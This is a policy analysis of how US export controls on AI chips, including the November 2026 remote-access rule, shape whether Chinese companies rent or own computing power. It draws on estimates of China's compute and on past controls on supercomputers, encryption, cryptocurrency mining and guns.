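A Chinese company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them in another country. Such renting was legal at any scale until November 2026, and by one estimate it supplies more of China's AI computing power than any other source. The United States restricted purchases in 2022 and renting four years later, so China provides evidence on switching both from owning to renting and from renting to owning. Companies elsewhere have also moved some work from the cloud to their own machines, but mostly for reasons unrelated to AI rules.

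### How much computing power China rents

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published after the Supermicro arrests of March 2026, estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is about 14% of a world total of 20 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
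| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The rented part is the least certain. ChinaTalk listed data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies, gave each a range of possible sizes, and multiplied the result to allow for unreported rentals. The biggest variable is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Smaller deals are better documented. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia and that Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell GPUs through a Japanese provider. Together, these two deals come to about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the rented total.

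The range for the total seems to run from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The four estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high. If their errors were unrelated, the range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million, though the ranges for renting and smuggling are partly guesswork.

Two other figures support the estimate. A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated the total from the computing power needed to train and run China's models and also got about 2.8 million, though with ranges this wide, such a close match is partly luck. A reader of the article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It equals only about 800,000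 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

The total is probably higher now, because smuggling seems to have grown in 2026. In *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses around 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, though much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The average prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

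### Did restrictions on buying lead to renting?

The timing suggests that they did. Asia-Pacific data-center companies borrowed almost nothing in 2023 but have since taken out more than $49 billion in loans, according to Bloomberg figures in Faisal (2026), *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. TechSpot reports that a data-center executive in Singapore told the Financial Times that renting there was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and had to obey the export rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that at least eleven state-linked organizations had also sought restricted US technology through cloud services.

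Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia, but DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its model in China, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. Some renting would have happened even without controls, because ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and it makes sense to serve them from nearby data centers.

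No study has isolated how much of the renting the export controls caused. If they caused all of it and left China about 3.2 million H100-equivalents short, the same shortfall assumed in the calculation for smuggled chips, renting would have filled at most roughly 32% of the shortfall, compared with about 21% for smuggling. If half of the renting would have happened anyway, its share falls to about 19%.

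Distance from data centers seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented computing power for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk doubts they can use much of it this way because of the communication delay. The chips that train a model need fast links to each other, but the developer can be anywhere. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB at 16 bits, which an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second can send to China in about four and a half hours. One commenter on the ChinaTalk article suggests that China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

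### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

In November 2026, the United States began requiring a license for data centers that supply Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 758 H100s. Some Chinese companies had already tried to secure computing power before such a rule took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes an account from three unnamed people, who said that some companies had asked data centers about reserving capacity and that a major cloud provider was discussing it.

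This was buying in advance, but reserving computing power gives much less protection than stockpiling chips. The US government can't easily take back a chip that is already in a Chinese server hall, whereas the new rule applies to existing rental contracts after a 90-day grace period. Chinese companies now have a reason to prefer owning chips even when renting is cheaper.

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. By November 9, Nvidia had already told cloud partners that most of their business had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips told "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out AI computing power, that they would supply no chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese customers. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds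 from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to two people who spoke to CNBC. The legal threshold has little practical effect if suppliers refuse to sell to anyone with Chinese customers.

Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers have offered other buyers thousands of B300s meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Even 10,000 B300s would be only about 25,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of what ChinaTalk estimates China rents. Asian data centers are also seeking American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Most of that month came before the rule, so other causes may have contributed. If the rule did lower rents, it made owning chips more attractive to Chinese companies and renting them more attractive to everyone else.

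Banks reacted quickly too. Four loans for data centers with Chinese customers, worth $7.8 billion in total, ran into trouble within days:

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Banks delayed it and asked for stricter terms |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks are reassessing it |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | At least one bank declined |
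| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back |

Faisal reports that no deal had collapsed by late November. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) adds that lenders increasingly want to see a US export license before they release money for chips. The credit-rating company S&P expects lenders to stay cautious even if Washington reverses the rule.

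The broadest estimate of the damage is SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Tencent's contracts in Japan cost about $80,000 per chip. At that price, $12.58 billion would pay for about 157,000 Blackwell chips, or 390,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of what ChinaTalk estimates China rents. But SemiAnalysis's total doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and much of it probably concerns data centers that are not yet running. In that case, the rule has so far reduced Chinese companies' future growth more than the computing power they were already using.

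The rule's effects will be clearer after February 17, 2027, when the grace period ends. Alibaba, which has been expanding abroad, said on the day the rule took effect that it was still working out the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

### Where the rented work could go

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to train models in China and run them abroad, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI. This would make it easier to comply with the rule, because running models is much less likely to exceed its limit than training them. Running models abroad also keeps them close to foreign users.

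Both parts of this forecast could be wrong. Companies can run models abroad only if data centers there can still get chips, and suppliers are now turning away data centers with Chinese customers. Training in China needs powerful chips, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, Huawei is short of memory, and workstation cards are poorly suited to large training runs. Chinese companies might train fewer or smaller models for a while.

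Chinese companies could also be renting computing power in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Because the chips never leave the country, export rules largely do not apply. A large Chinese cluster in the United States would attract political attention, though, and Congress could close this route too.

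Smugglers may also gain, because the rule has left surplus chips in Southeast Asia while prices in China are high. Downing reports that a rack of B300s was selling for $2.8 million on the black market even before the rule. Stan reports that traders in Shenzhen are still offering B300 servers. If many of the surplus chips end up in China, the rule will have replaced rented computing power with owned computing power, which Washington can no longer cut off.

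The strongest sign so far of a move to ownership is the surge in Chinese orders for workstation cards, but the surge began before the rule and the orders are probably inflated. Nobody has yet shown that a particular Chinese company replaced a rented cluster with its own machines.

### Companies and individuals elsewhere

Outside China and the other countries the controls target, hardly anyone has faced a limit on renting AI chips. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, but never put the requirement into force. Surveys of companies leaving the cloud therefore mostly measure motives other than avoiding such limits.

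In a 2024 Barclays survey, 83% of chief information officers planned to move some work from public clouds to private ones or to their own machines, up from 43% in 2020. That figure includes companies that planned to move as little as one database. The research firm IDC found at about the same time that only 8% to 9% of companies planned to move everything. Both surveys covered all kinds of computing, most of which needs no GPU, and a "private cloud" can be in a rented building.

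Companies often switch from renting computing power to owning it to save money. The software company 37signals was paying $3.2 million a year for cloud services when it decided to leave. Its co-founder, David Heinemeier Hansson, wrote in 2024 that it had spent about $700,000 on servers and cut its annual cloud bill to $1.3 million. No change in the rules prompted the move. The company's workload was steady and predictable, which suits owned machines because they rarely sit idle.

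By the same arithmetic, renting is often cheaper for individuals. The team that trained Puro-2B assumed that an RTX 5090 rents for about 31 cents an hour. At that price, a buyer who paid $1,999 for the card would need about nine months of continuous use to recover the cost, even with free electricity. At two hours a day, it would take almost nine years. Some versions cost $8,500 in October 2026, which would take more than three years of continuous use to recover at the same rent, though rents have probably risen as well. People who buy a card for a few hours of AI a week must have a reason other than saving money, such as playing games or keeping their documents private.

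Privacy is harder to separate from regulation. A hospital may run a model on its own server because patients expect confidentiality, because a health-privacy law makes it risky to send records to a cloud company, or both. But such a law regulates data, not chips, so the hospital's response to it is little evidence of what the hospital would do if the government limited how much computing power it could rent.

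Supply can also affect whether users rent or buy GPUs. When cloud companies run out, customers have a reason to buy their own, but the same shortage makes the cards expensive.

Sales figures for "AI PCs" are even less informative. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that these computers would make up 31% of that year's PC sales, or about 78 million machines. An AI PC has a processor section for AI tasks, which manufacturers now include in many ordinary laptops. Most buyers were probably replacing an old computer, and few of these machines have enough memory for a large language model. No survey or sales series isolates purchases people made because a rule limited their access to the cloud.

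### The EU's privacy law and firms' computing

The best evidence on how regulation changes firms' use of the cloud comes from a study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This privacy law, in force since May 2018, made it more costly and legally risky for companies to keep personal data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the law.

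Their method assumes that without the GDPR, EU firms' cloud use would have changed in the same way as US firms'. Suppose both groups started with 100 units of stored data. If the US firms then grew to 200 units and the EU firms to only 148, the law left EU storage 26% lower than it would have been, even though it grew by almost half. The researchers found this 26% reduction in storage and a 15% reduction in computing, so EU firms had about 13% less data for each unit of computing. They estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data.

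Those records can't show by themselves whether firms moved work to machines they owned, because the cloud provider would see the same drop whether a firm deleted a quarter of its data or moved it to its own server. Deletion seems more likely to explain most of the drop. The GDPR also applies to data on a company's own server, so moving it there would not have avoided the law. In addition, firms that moved whole jobs out of the cloud would have cut their cloud storage and computing by similar amounts, but storage fell much more.

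In July 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The ruling made American cloud companies a riskier choice and gave some firms a reason to move, but they could switch to a European cloud without buying any machines.

The study is still relevant to AI chips because it shows that regulation can change how much computing firms do within a few years. But unlike the GDPR, a limit on renting AI chips would apply only to rented machines, so firms would have much more to gain by switching to owned ones. The 15% fall in computing is therefore weak evidence of how many would switch.

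### Why open-weight models matter

People who use closed models, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, can't move them to other machines because the developers keep the parameters. For these users, owning hardware can replace access to a closed model only if they can download another model that is nearly as good. ByteDance and Alibaba can run their own models on whatever chips they own, but most other companies and individuals depend on the models that developers choose to publish.

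Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, so a company with a server hall currently gives up little by switching to open-weight models. Someone limited to one gaming card is further behind. The three-month figure is an average across many tests, and the gap may be wider for a particular user's work.

The small gap makes limits on renting less effective against people who only want to run models. If the gap grew to two years, owned machines would be a much poorer substitute for renting, even with the same hardware. That could happen if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Moonshot did publish the weights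 of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model in Raschka's comparison, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them regardless of what Moonshot does next.

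## Past controls on computing: supercomputers, encryption and cryptocurrency mining

Governments and manufacturers restricted computing several times before the controls on AI chips. In the 1990s, the United States limited exports of supercomputers and encryption software. In 2021, China banned cryptocurrency mining, and Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards less attractive to miners. People found ways around all four restrictions, but they often had advantages that buyers of restricted AI chips lack.

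### Supercomputer thresholds

US export rules in the 1990s rated computers in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a forerunner of TPP. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the government kept raising the limit. The first two figures in the table are the government's definition of a supercomputer. The others are the speeds above which civilian buyers in China and Russia needed a license.

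| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years as the government tried to keep up with ordinary products. In August 2000, manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, and the government set the limit just above that. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed of a "supercomputer" under the 1992 definition. With AI chips, Nvidia has mostly adjusted its products to the limit instead, designing them to fit below a TPP threshold that has stayed at 4,800 since 2022.

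Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a method for choosing the limit. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only under three conditions:

- Some important military problems require very fast computers.
- Countries that worry the United States have the skills to use such computers for those problems.
- Officials and sellers can control who gets them.

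The limit should therefore be above the speed of computers that nobody can control and below the speed that the military uses require. Estimates from mid-1995 put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and the start of important military uses at around 7,000, which left a narrow range for a useful limit. But the uncontrollable level was expected to reach about 7,500 by 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

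In their view, a computer is hard to control when it is small and cheap, dealers sell it in large numbers, and its owner can upgrade it without the maker's help. Gaming cards fit most of this description much better than data-center GPUs do.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that Goodman and colleagues had offered no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. They had also given only vague cutoffs, such as sales of between 200 and several thousand units. GAO's analysis suggested that, because Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls, China and Russia could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. GAO testimony from the same month, also titled *Export Controls*, adds that US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign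 competitors in these countries.

The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, said that the forecast by Goodman and colleagues had proved correct and that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by 1997. Both could be right, because such computers were common on the world market but most came from American companies or from allies with their own controls. Foreign rivals therefore did little to weaken the supercomputer controls, which became ineffective mainly because ordinary American computers reached the controlled speeds.

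Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker, because fewer and fewer military uses strongly met all three conditions.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking slower computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective for this reason. Engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and the clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best parallel supercomputers.

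India had turned to ordinary processors much earlier. In 1986, its weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Several Indian institutes then began building their own machines, partly because of these restrictions and partly because foreign supercomputers were expensive. According to Goodman and colleagues, one institute introduced the Param 8600 in 1992. It combined 64 commercially available processors, which India could buy but had no factories to make. Its peak speed was 1.5 billion operations a second, roughly eight times the US limit that year.

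Nobody seems to have counted the clusters that restricted buyers built. A US House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking slower computers to get more computing power, but most Chinese buyers had little need to do this. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* reports that the United States approved 4,092 high-performance computers for China, Russia and other sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. Only 3.4% of all the computers needed a license. Buyers can also often get what they want by waiting when the government keeps raising the performance limit.

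Clusters did not suit calculations that could not run in parallel, or some battlefield uses that needed answers too quickly. A Defense Department official wanted to keep controlling the specialized supercomputers that could do such work, about 300 of which were sold each year. Training a frontier AI model is somewhat similar because, although the work can be split into parts, those parts depend on fast links.

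The main difference from today is in the processors. By 1995, nearly all massively parallel supercomputers used technology developed for workstations, so someone building a cluster could buy much the same processors and lost performance mostly because of the links and software. Replacing H100s with RTX 5090s also means slower links, but the RTX 5090 is itself much slower for training and has less memory.

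### Why ordinary processors caught up

Ordinary processors improved so quickly because they had a much larger market. Goodman and colleagues put 1994 sales of parallel computers and high-end multiprocessor systems at $2.5 billion, compared with $75 billion for personal computers and $30 billion for cheaper workstations. Chipmakers could spread the cost of a better design over millions of machines, and supercomputer builders then adopted the same chips.

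Market incentives undermined the supercomputer controls, but they now support the controls on AI chips. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia earned $51.2 billion from data centers and $4.3 billion from gaming. This gives it a strong reason to put its best designs and fastest memory into data-center products first, and data-center GPUs have been pulling ahead of gaming cards.

Gaming cards can still overtake a fixed threshold while falling further behind the best chips. The RTX 5090's TPP is about a third higher than that of the A100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip of 2020. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the controls. GAO lists 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on computers above 20,000, the previous limit. A design problem that needed 20,000 MTOPS in 1998 needed no more two years later, so ordinary computers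 eventually became fast enough for it. Developers of frontier AI, by contrast, use several times as much computing power for training each year. The supercomputer case therefore counts more against trying to deny China a particular military use of AI than against trying to slow its progress at the frontier.

The old controls also relied on a flawed measure, MTOPS, which did not account for how quickly a computer could read its memory or how its processors exchanged data. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that it was no longer valid. The government had replaced it by 2006 with a new unit, weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). TPP also leaves out memory speed and data exchange between processors, as the H20 showed.

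Several ideas from that period have come back. GAO's 2000 study lists proposals to control computers by memory bandwidth, attach tracking devices to them and restrict the equipment that links them. The government has since restricted the H20 partly because of its memory bandwidth, and the Chip Security Act would require location checks. Experts at the time objected that users could tamper with tracking devices and that the devices would not reveal what a computer was doing. Both objections still apply. The experts also thought it would be very hard to restrict networking equipment because companies around the world made it. That objection is weaker for AI chips because Nvidia makes the fastest link between its GPUs.

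### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A longer key is harder to guess, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Until 1996, the United States treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then allowed exports of some products with keys of up to 56 bits if their makers planned to add a way to recover keys. It simplified the rules in January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

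A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, too few to be secure even in the 1990s. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, cracked a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 ordinary workstations. An exported American product limited to 40-bit keys could therefore be close to useless for a bank. Buyers limited to slow AI chips, by contrast, can at least use more of them or wait longer for results.

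Foreign companies sold encryption products that American companies could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up 22% from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997, about a year and a half earlier. It found that at least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

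Some foreign products were direct substitutes for restricted American ones. Baltimore Technologies, a British and Irish company, sold software that protected web traffic with 128-bit encryption, while exported American browsers were limited to 40 bits. Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. According to a US government advisory group quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat had half of the European internet banking market by 1998, and encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue.

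Brokat's rise resembles what critics of the chip controls fear from Huawei. A restriction on one feature gave a foreign company its first customers, and it then sold them other products. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the internet boom collapsed.

The product counts are weak evidence of how much business moved abroad because they don't account for how many people used each product. Part of the growth also came from better searching. For example, five of Mexico's six products came from a company founded in 1996, so some may have existed before the previous count. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the export limits, paid for part of the research. A 1996 government study had found that American companies still dominated the world software market, although it warned that the controls might have discouraged them from improving their security features.

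A large foreign encryption industry does not depend on US restrictions either. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 546 foreign products 16 years after the US export rules changed. The two surveys used different methods, so this figure is not directly comparable with 805, but it suggests that the export limits did not create the whole industry.

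Software is also easier to copy than chips. Once somebody abroad had written a good encryption program, anyone could copy it at almost no cost. In 1997, volunteers in Europe recreated the American program PGP from its source code, which had been printed in books that could be legally exported. A company that can design an AI accelerator still has to manufacture each one, and Huawei does not have enough memory to make as many as it could sell.

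The encryption case is a much better guide to other parts of AI, because a published training method or an open-weight model spreads as easily as PGP did.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners use specialized chips to make trillions of guesses at a number that meets a certain condition, and the first to find one earns new coins. China was the center of this industry until 2021. Its government announced a crackdown that May, several provinces closed mines in June, and a nationwide ban followed in September.

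The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the computing power that mines Bitcoin:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The American share doubled by August, mostly because the global total shrank when China's miners switched off. If nothing else had changed, the American share would have risen to 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15%. The doubling therefore does not mean that the number of machines in America had doubled.

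China's ban on cryptocurrency mining drove much of it out of the country but reduced the world total for only about half a year. Global mining power fell by 38% in June and recovered by about the end of the year, as miners shipped their machines to places with cheap power while others installed new ones. By then, the American share was more than twice what it had been in April.

China's measured share of mining rose from zero in August to 22% in September, but miners could not have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Cambridge locates miners by their internet addresses, and its researchers suspected that some Chinese miners had hidden theirs during the summer and later became less careful. China's share probably never reached zero and fell by only a little more than half. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, still put it at about 14% in late 2025.

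This casts doubt on the idea that large-scale computing is easy to detect because it uses so much electricity. If Bitcoin mining used about 100 terawatt-hours a year, the 21% that took place in China despite the government's ban used an average of 2.4 gigawatts, about 14 times the power of Huawei's Horinger data center. Some miners may have been well hidden, but at this scale it seems likely that some local officials knew and did nothing. Controls on AI chips could fail in the same way where local authorities profit from the data centers.

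Mining is unusually easy to scatter, however. Each guess is independent, so 10,000 machines find as many coins spread across 100 sites as they do at one. The sites exchange very little data and don't need fast links. Frontier training loses efficiency when spread out this way, while running finished models is much more like mining. The persistence of Chinese mining is therefore a reason to doubt that any government could stop people from running AI models on scattered hardware, but it is much weaker evidence that frontier training could be hidden.

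China's ban also applied to an activity inside its borders, whereas US chip controls are meant to keep machines out of China. Miners could stay in business by moving their machines to Texas, since a coin is worth the same anywhere. Chinese AI companies could similarly get around the US controls by using chips in another country. Many did so by renting them, which required no license at any scale until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

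### Nvidia's limit on mining with gaming cards

Miners of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly used gaming graphics cards instead of specialized chips. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 mid-range and high-end cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of all sales, for roughly $500 million. Gamers complained that they could not find cards at normal prices.

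Nvidia tried to sell different hardware to gamers and cryptocurrency miners. In February 2021, it launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card that ran at half speed when it detected Ethereum mining, and in May it extended the limit to new versions of most of its other gaming cards. It also announced a line of mining processors, called CMP, that could not connect to a monitor.

The mining line sold poorly. Nvidia earned $550 million from it in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, only $24 million of it in the last quarter, while gaming brought in about $12.5 billion. Miners had good reason to prefer gaming cards, which they could sell to gamers when mining stopped being profitable. A similar problem could affect any special product for restricted AI users, because buyers will pay less for hardware they can't resell or use for anything else.

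Gaming cards became cheaper after Nvidia extended its mining limit, but the limit probably explains little of the drop. The German website 3DCenter, which tracked shop prices, found Nvidia's newest cards selling for about three times their list price in mid-May 2021 and about one and a half times in July. Over the same weeks, the price of Ethereum's currency roughly halved, and China was closing its cryptocurrency mines. AMD's gaming cards, which had no mining limit, also became much cheaper.

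Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the card's mining limit. Later in 2021, mining programs raised other limited cards from half to about 70% of their full mining speed, and in May 2022 they restored full speed. Card prices should then have risen if the limit had been holding them down, but they kept falling because mining was becoming less profitable. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

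This experience is a warning for proposals to build usage limits into AI chips. Although Nvidia designed both the chip and its software, the limit lasted only about 15 months. Users had a strong incentive to defeat it because doing so could double their income from a card. The security processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI accelerators would be harder to defeat because it would sit inside tamper-resistant hardware. However, the buyers would also be richer, and some would have a government's help.

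AI work on a gaming card would also be harder to detect than mining was. Ethereum mining was a single calculation with a recognizable pattern. AI models come in many forms, and recent games use AI themselves to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so a limit that slowed AI in general could also slow games.

A limit that applies to every program may last longer than one that depends on detecting the user's purpose. Nvidia halves its gaming cards' training speed whatever program is running, and Schultheis and Alistarh still had to work within that limit in 2025, three years after the RTX 4090 went on sale. The limit has little effect on gamers because games rarely need the high-precision sums that it slows. Governments that want to keep future gaming cards out of large AI clusters might do better with fixed limits of this kind than with software that tries to recognize AI.

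## Natural experiments in firearms, drugs, cars and rare earths

Nobody knows what would have happened without the past controls on computing, so it is unclear how much of what followed was due to them. Economists have come closer to an answer for some other goods by using natural experiments, in which a restriction affects some places, products or industries more than others, as the EU's privacy law did. None of these goods is much like an AI chip, but each shares an important feature with one, such as a dominant supplier or a long working life.

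### Gun sales before expected restrictions

Before the 2008 US presidential election, many gun buyers feared that Barack Obama would tighten gun control if he won. Depetris-Chauvin (2015), in *Fear of Obama*, compared monthly gun purchases with Obama's chances of winning, measured by prices in a futures market where people bet on the result. His chances had a large effect on purchases, larger than that of the worsening economy. Depetris-Chauvin concludes that fear of future gun control caused part of the surge in purchases.

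The same method could work for chips. If people were betting on whether Congress would pass a chip bill, researchers could check whether GPU prices in China rose and fell with the odds. That would help separate the effect of buyers' fear of a restriction from the effect of general growth in demand for AI.

A second surge followed the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, when a gunman killed 20 children and six adults. Obama called for stricter gun laws the next month, and Congress voted them down in April 2013. *Firearms and accidental deaths* (Levine and McKnight, 2017) estimates from background checks that Americans bought three million more guns than they otherwise would have.

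If these buyers had only brought their purchases forward, sales should later have fallen below normal. Pacific Standard's *Sandy Hook Claimed Many More Lives Than We Realize* reports that Levine and McKnight found no such drop, so the scare probably added to the total number of guns. But a slow decline would be hard to detect, because three million fewer sales spread over ten years would be only 300,000 a year.

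WGBH (2017), a Boston broadcaster, reported that the surge led to about 60 more accidental deaths than normal. Levine told the station that when politicians debate a gun law but don't pass it, the debate's harms come with none of the law's possible benefits. A failed proposal to restrict gaming cards could have a similar result, because Chinese buyers would keep any extra cards they had bought.

It is harder to tell why people bought the guns, because a school shooting also makes some people want one for protection. Online searches for "buy gun" returned to normal once Congress had rejected the new laws, which suggests the prospect of those laws mattered, but public attention to the shooting would have faded by then anyway. Background checks are also an imperfect measure of sales, since one check can cover several guns and many private sales require none.

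### The 1994 assault weapons ban

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, known as assault weapons, but exempted those that already existed. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) tracked advertised prices and estimated production from makers' reports. Prices of AR-15-type rifles at least doubled in the year before the ban. After the ban took effect, prices fell back to about their 1992 level and stayed there until at least mid-1996.

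Production also rose sharply:

| Guns | Average per year, 1989–1993 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-15-type rifles | 38,511 | 66,042 | +71% |
| Intratec pistols | 33,578 | 102,682 | +206% |
| Three smaller groups | 19,048 | 34,854 | +83% |
| All of the above | 91,137 | 203,578 | +123% |
| Lorcin and Davis pistols (not banned) | 282,603 | 184,139 | −35% |

Makers produced about 112,000 more assault weapons than in an average year, or about 15 months of extra supply. This somewhat overstates the rush to beat the ban, because the figures include legal near-copies, some of which came out around the same time. A general boom in gun sales doesn't explain the increase, since makers of cheap unbanned pistols cut production.

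Dealers and collectors had expected the banned guns to become valuable. *The Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets* (Koper and Roth, 2002) attributes the fall in prices to the surge in production. For at least two years, then, the ban left Americans with more of these guns than before, and AR-15-type rifles cost about the same as in 1992.

Gun factories could double their output within a year, but Nvidia can't, because it depends on TSMC and a few memory makers. A rush for AI chips therefore raises prices more, and total production less, than a rush for guns does, though Chinese buyers can still get chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

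Speculators can keep restricted goods from other people for a while. Police requests to trace assault weapons found in criminal investigations fell by 20% in 1995, while requests for all guns fell by 11%. Thefts of assault weapons also fell by about 14% as a share of all thefts of semi-automatic guns. Roth and Koper infer that most of the exempt guns were still with dealers and collectors. But police trace only some of the guns they seize, and the study covers only two years, so it can't show where those guns went later. Similarly, AI companies couldn't use the RTX 4090s that traders in Shenzhen hoarded in October 2023 until the traders sold them.

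The law banned some guns by name and others by their features. For example, it banned a semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine if it had two features from a list that included a folding stock and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers responded with legal versions that differed only slightly from the banned guns. In April 1998, President Clinton banned imports of 58 such foreign models.

A technical test for gaming cards would probably work better than this, even if it also relied on a list of features. Removing a rifle's bayonet mount doesn't affect how well it shoots, but reducing a GPU's memory or slowing its links makes it worse at AI work. A maker that does this to pass the test has done much of what the regulator wanted.

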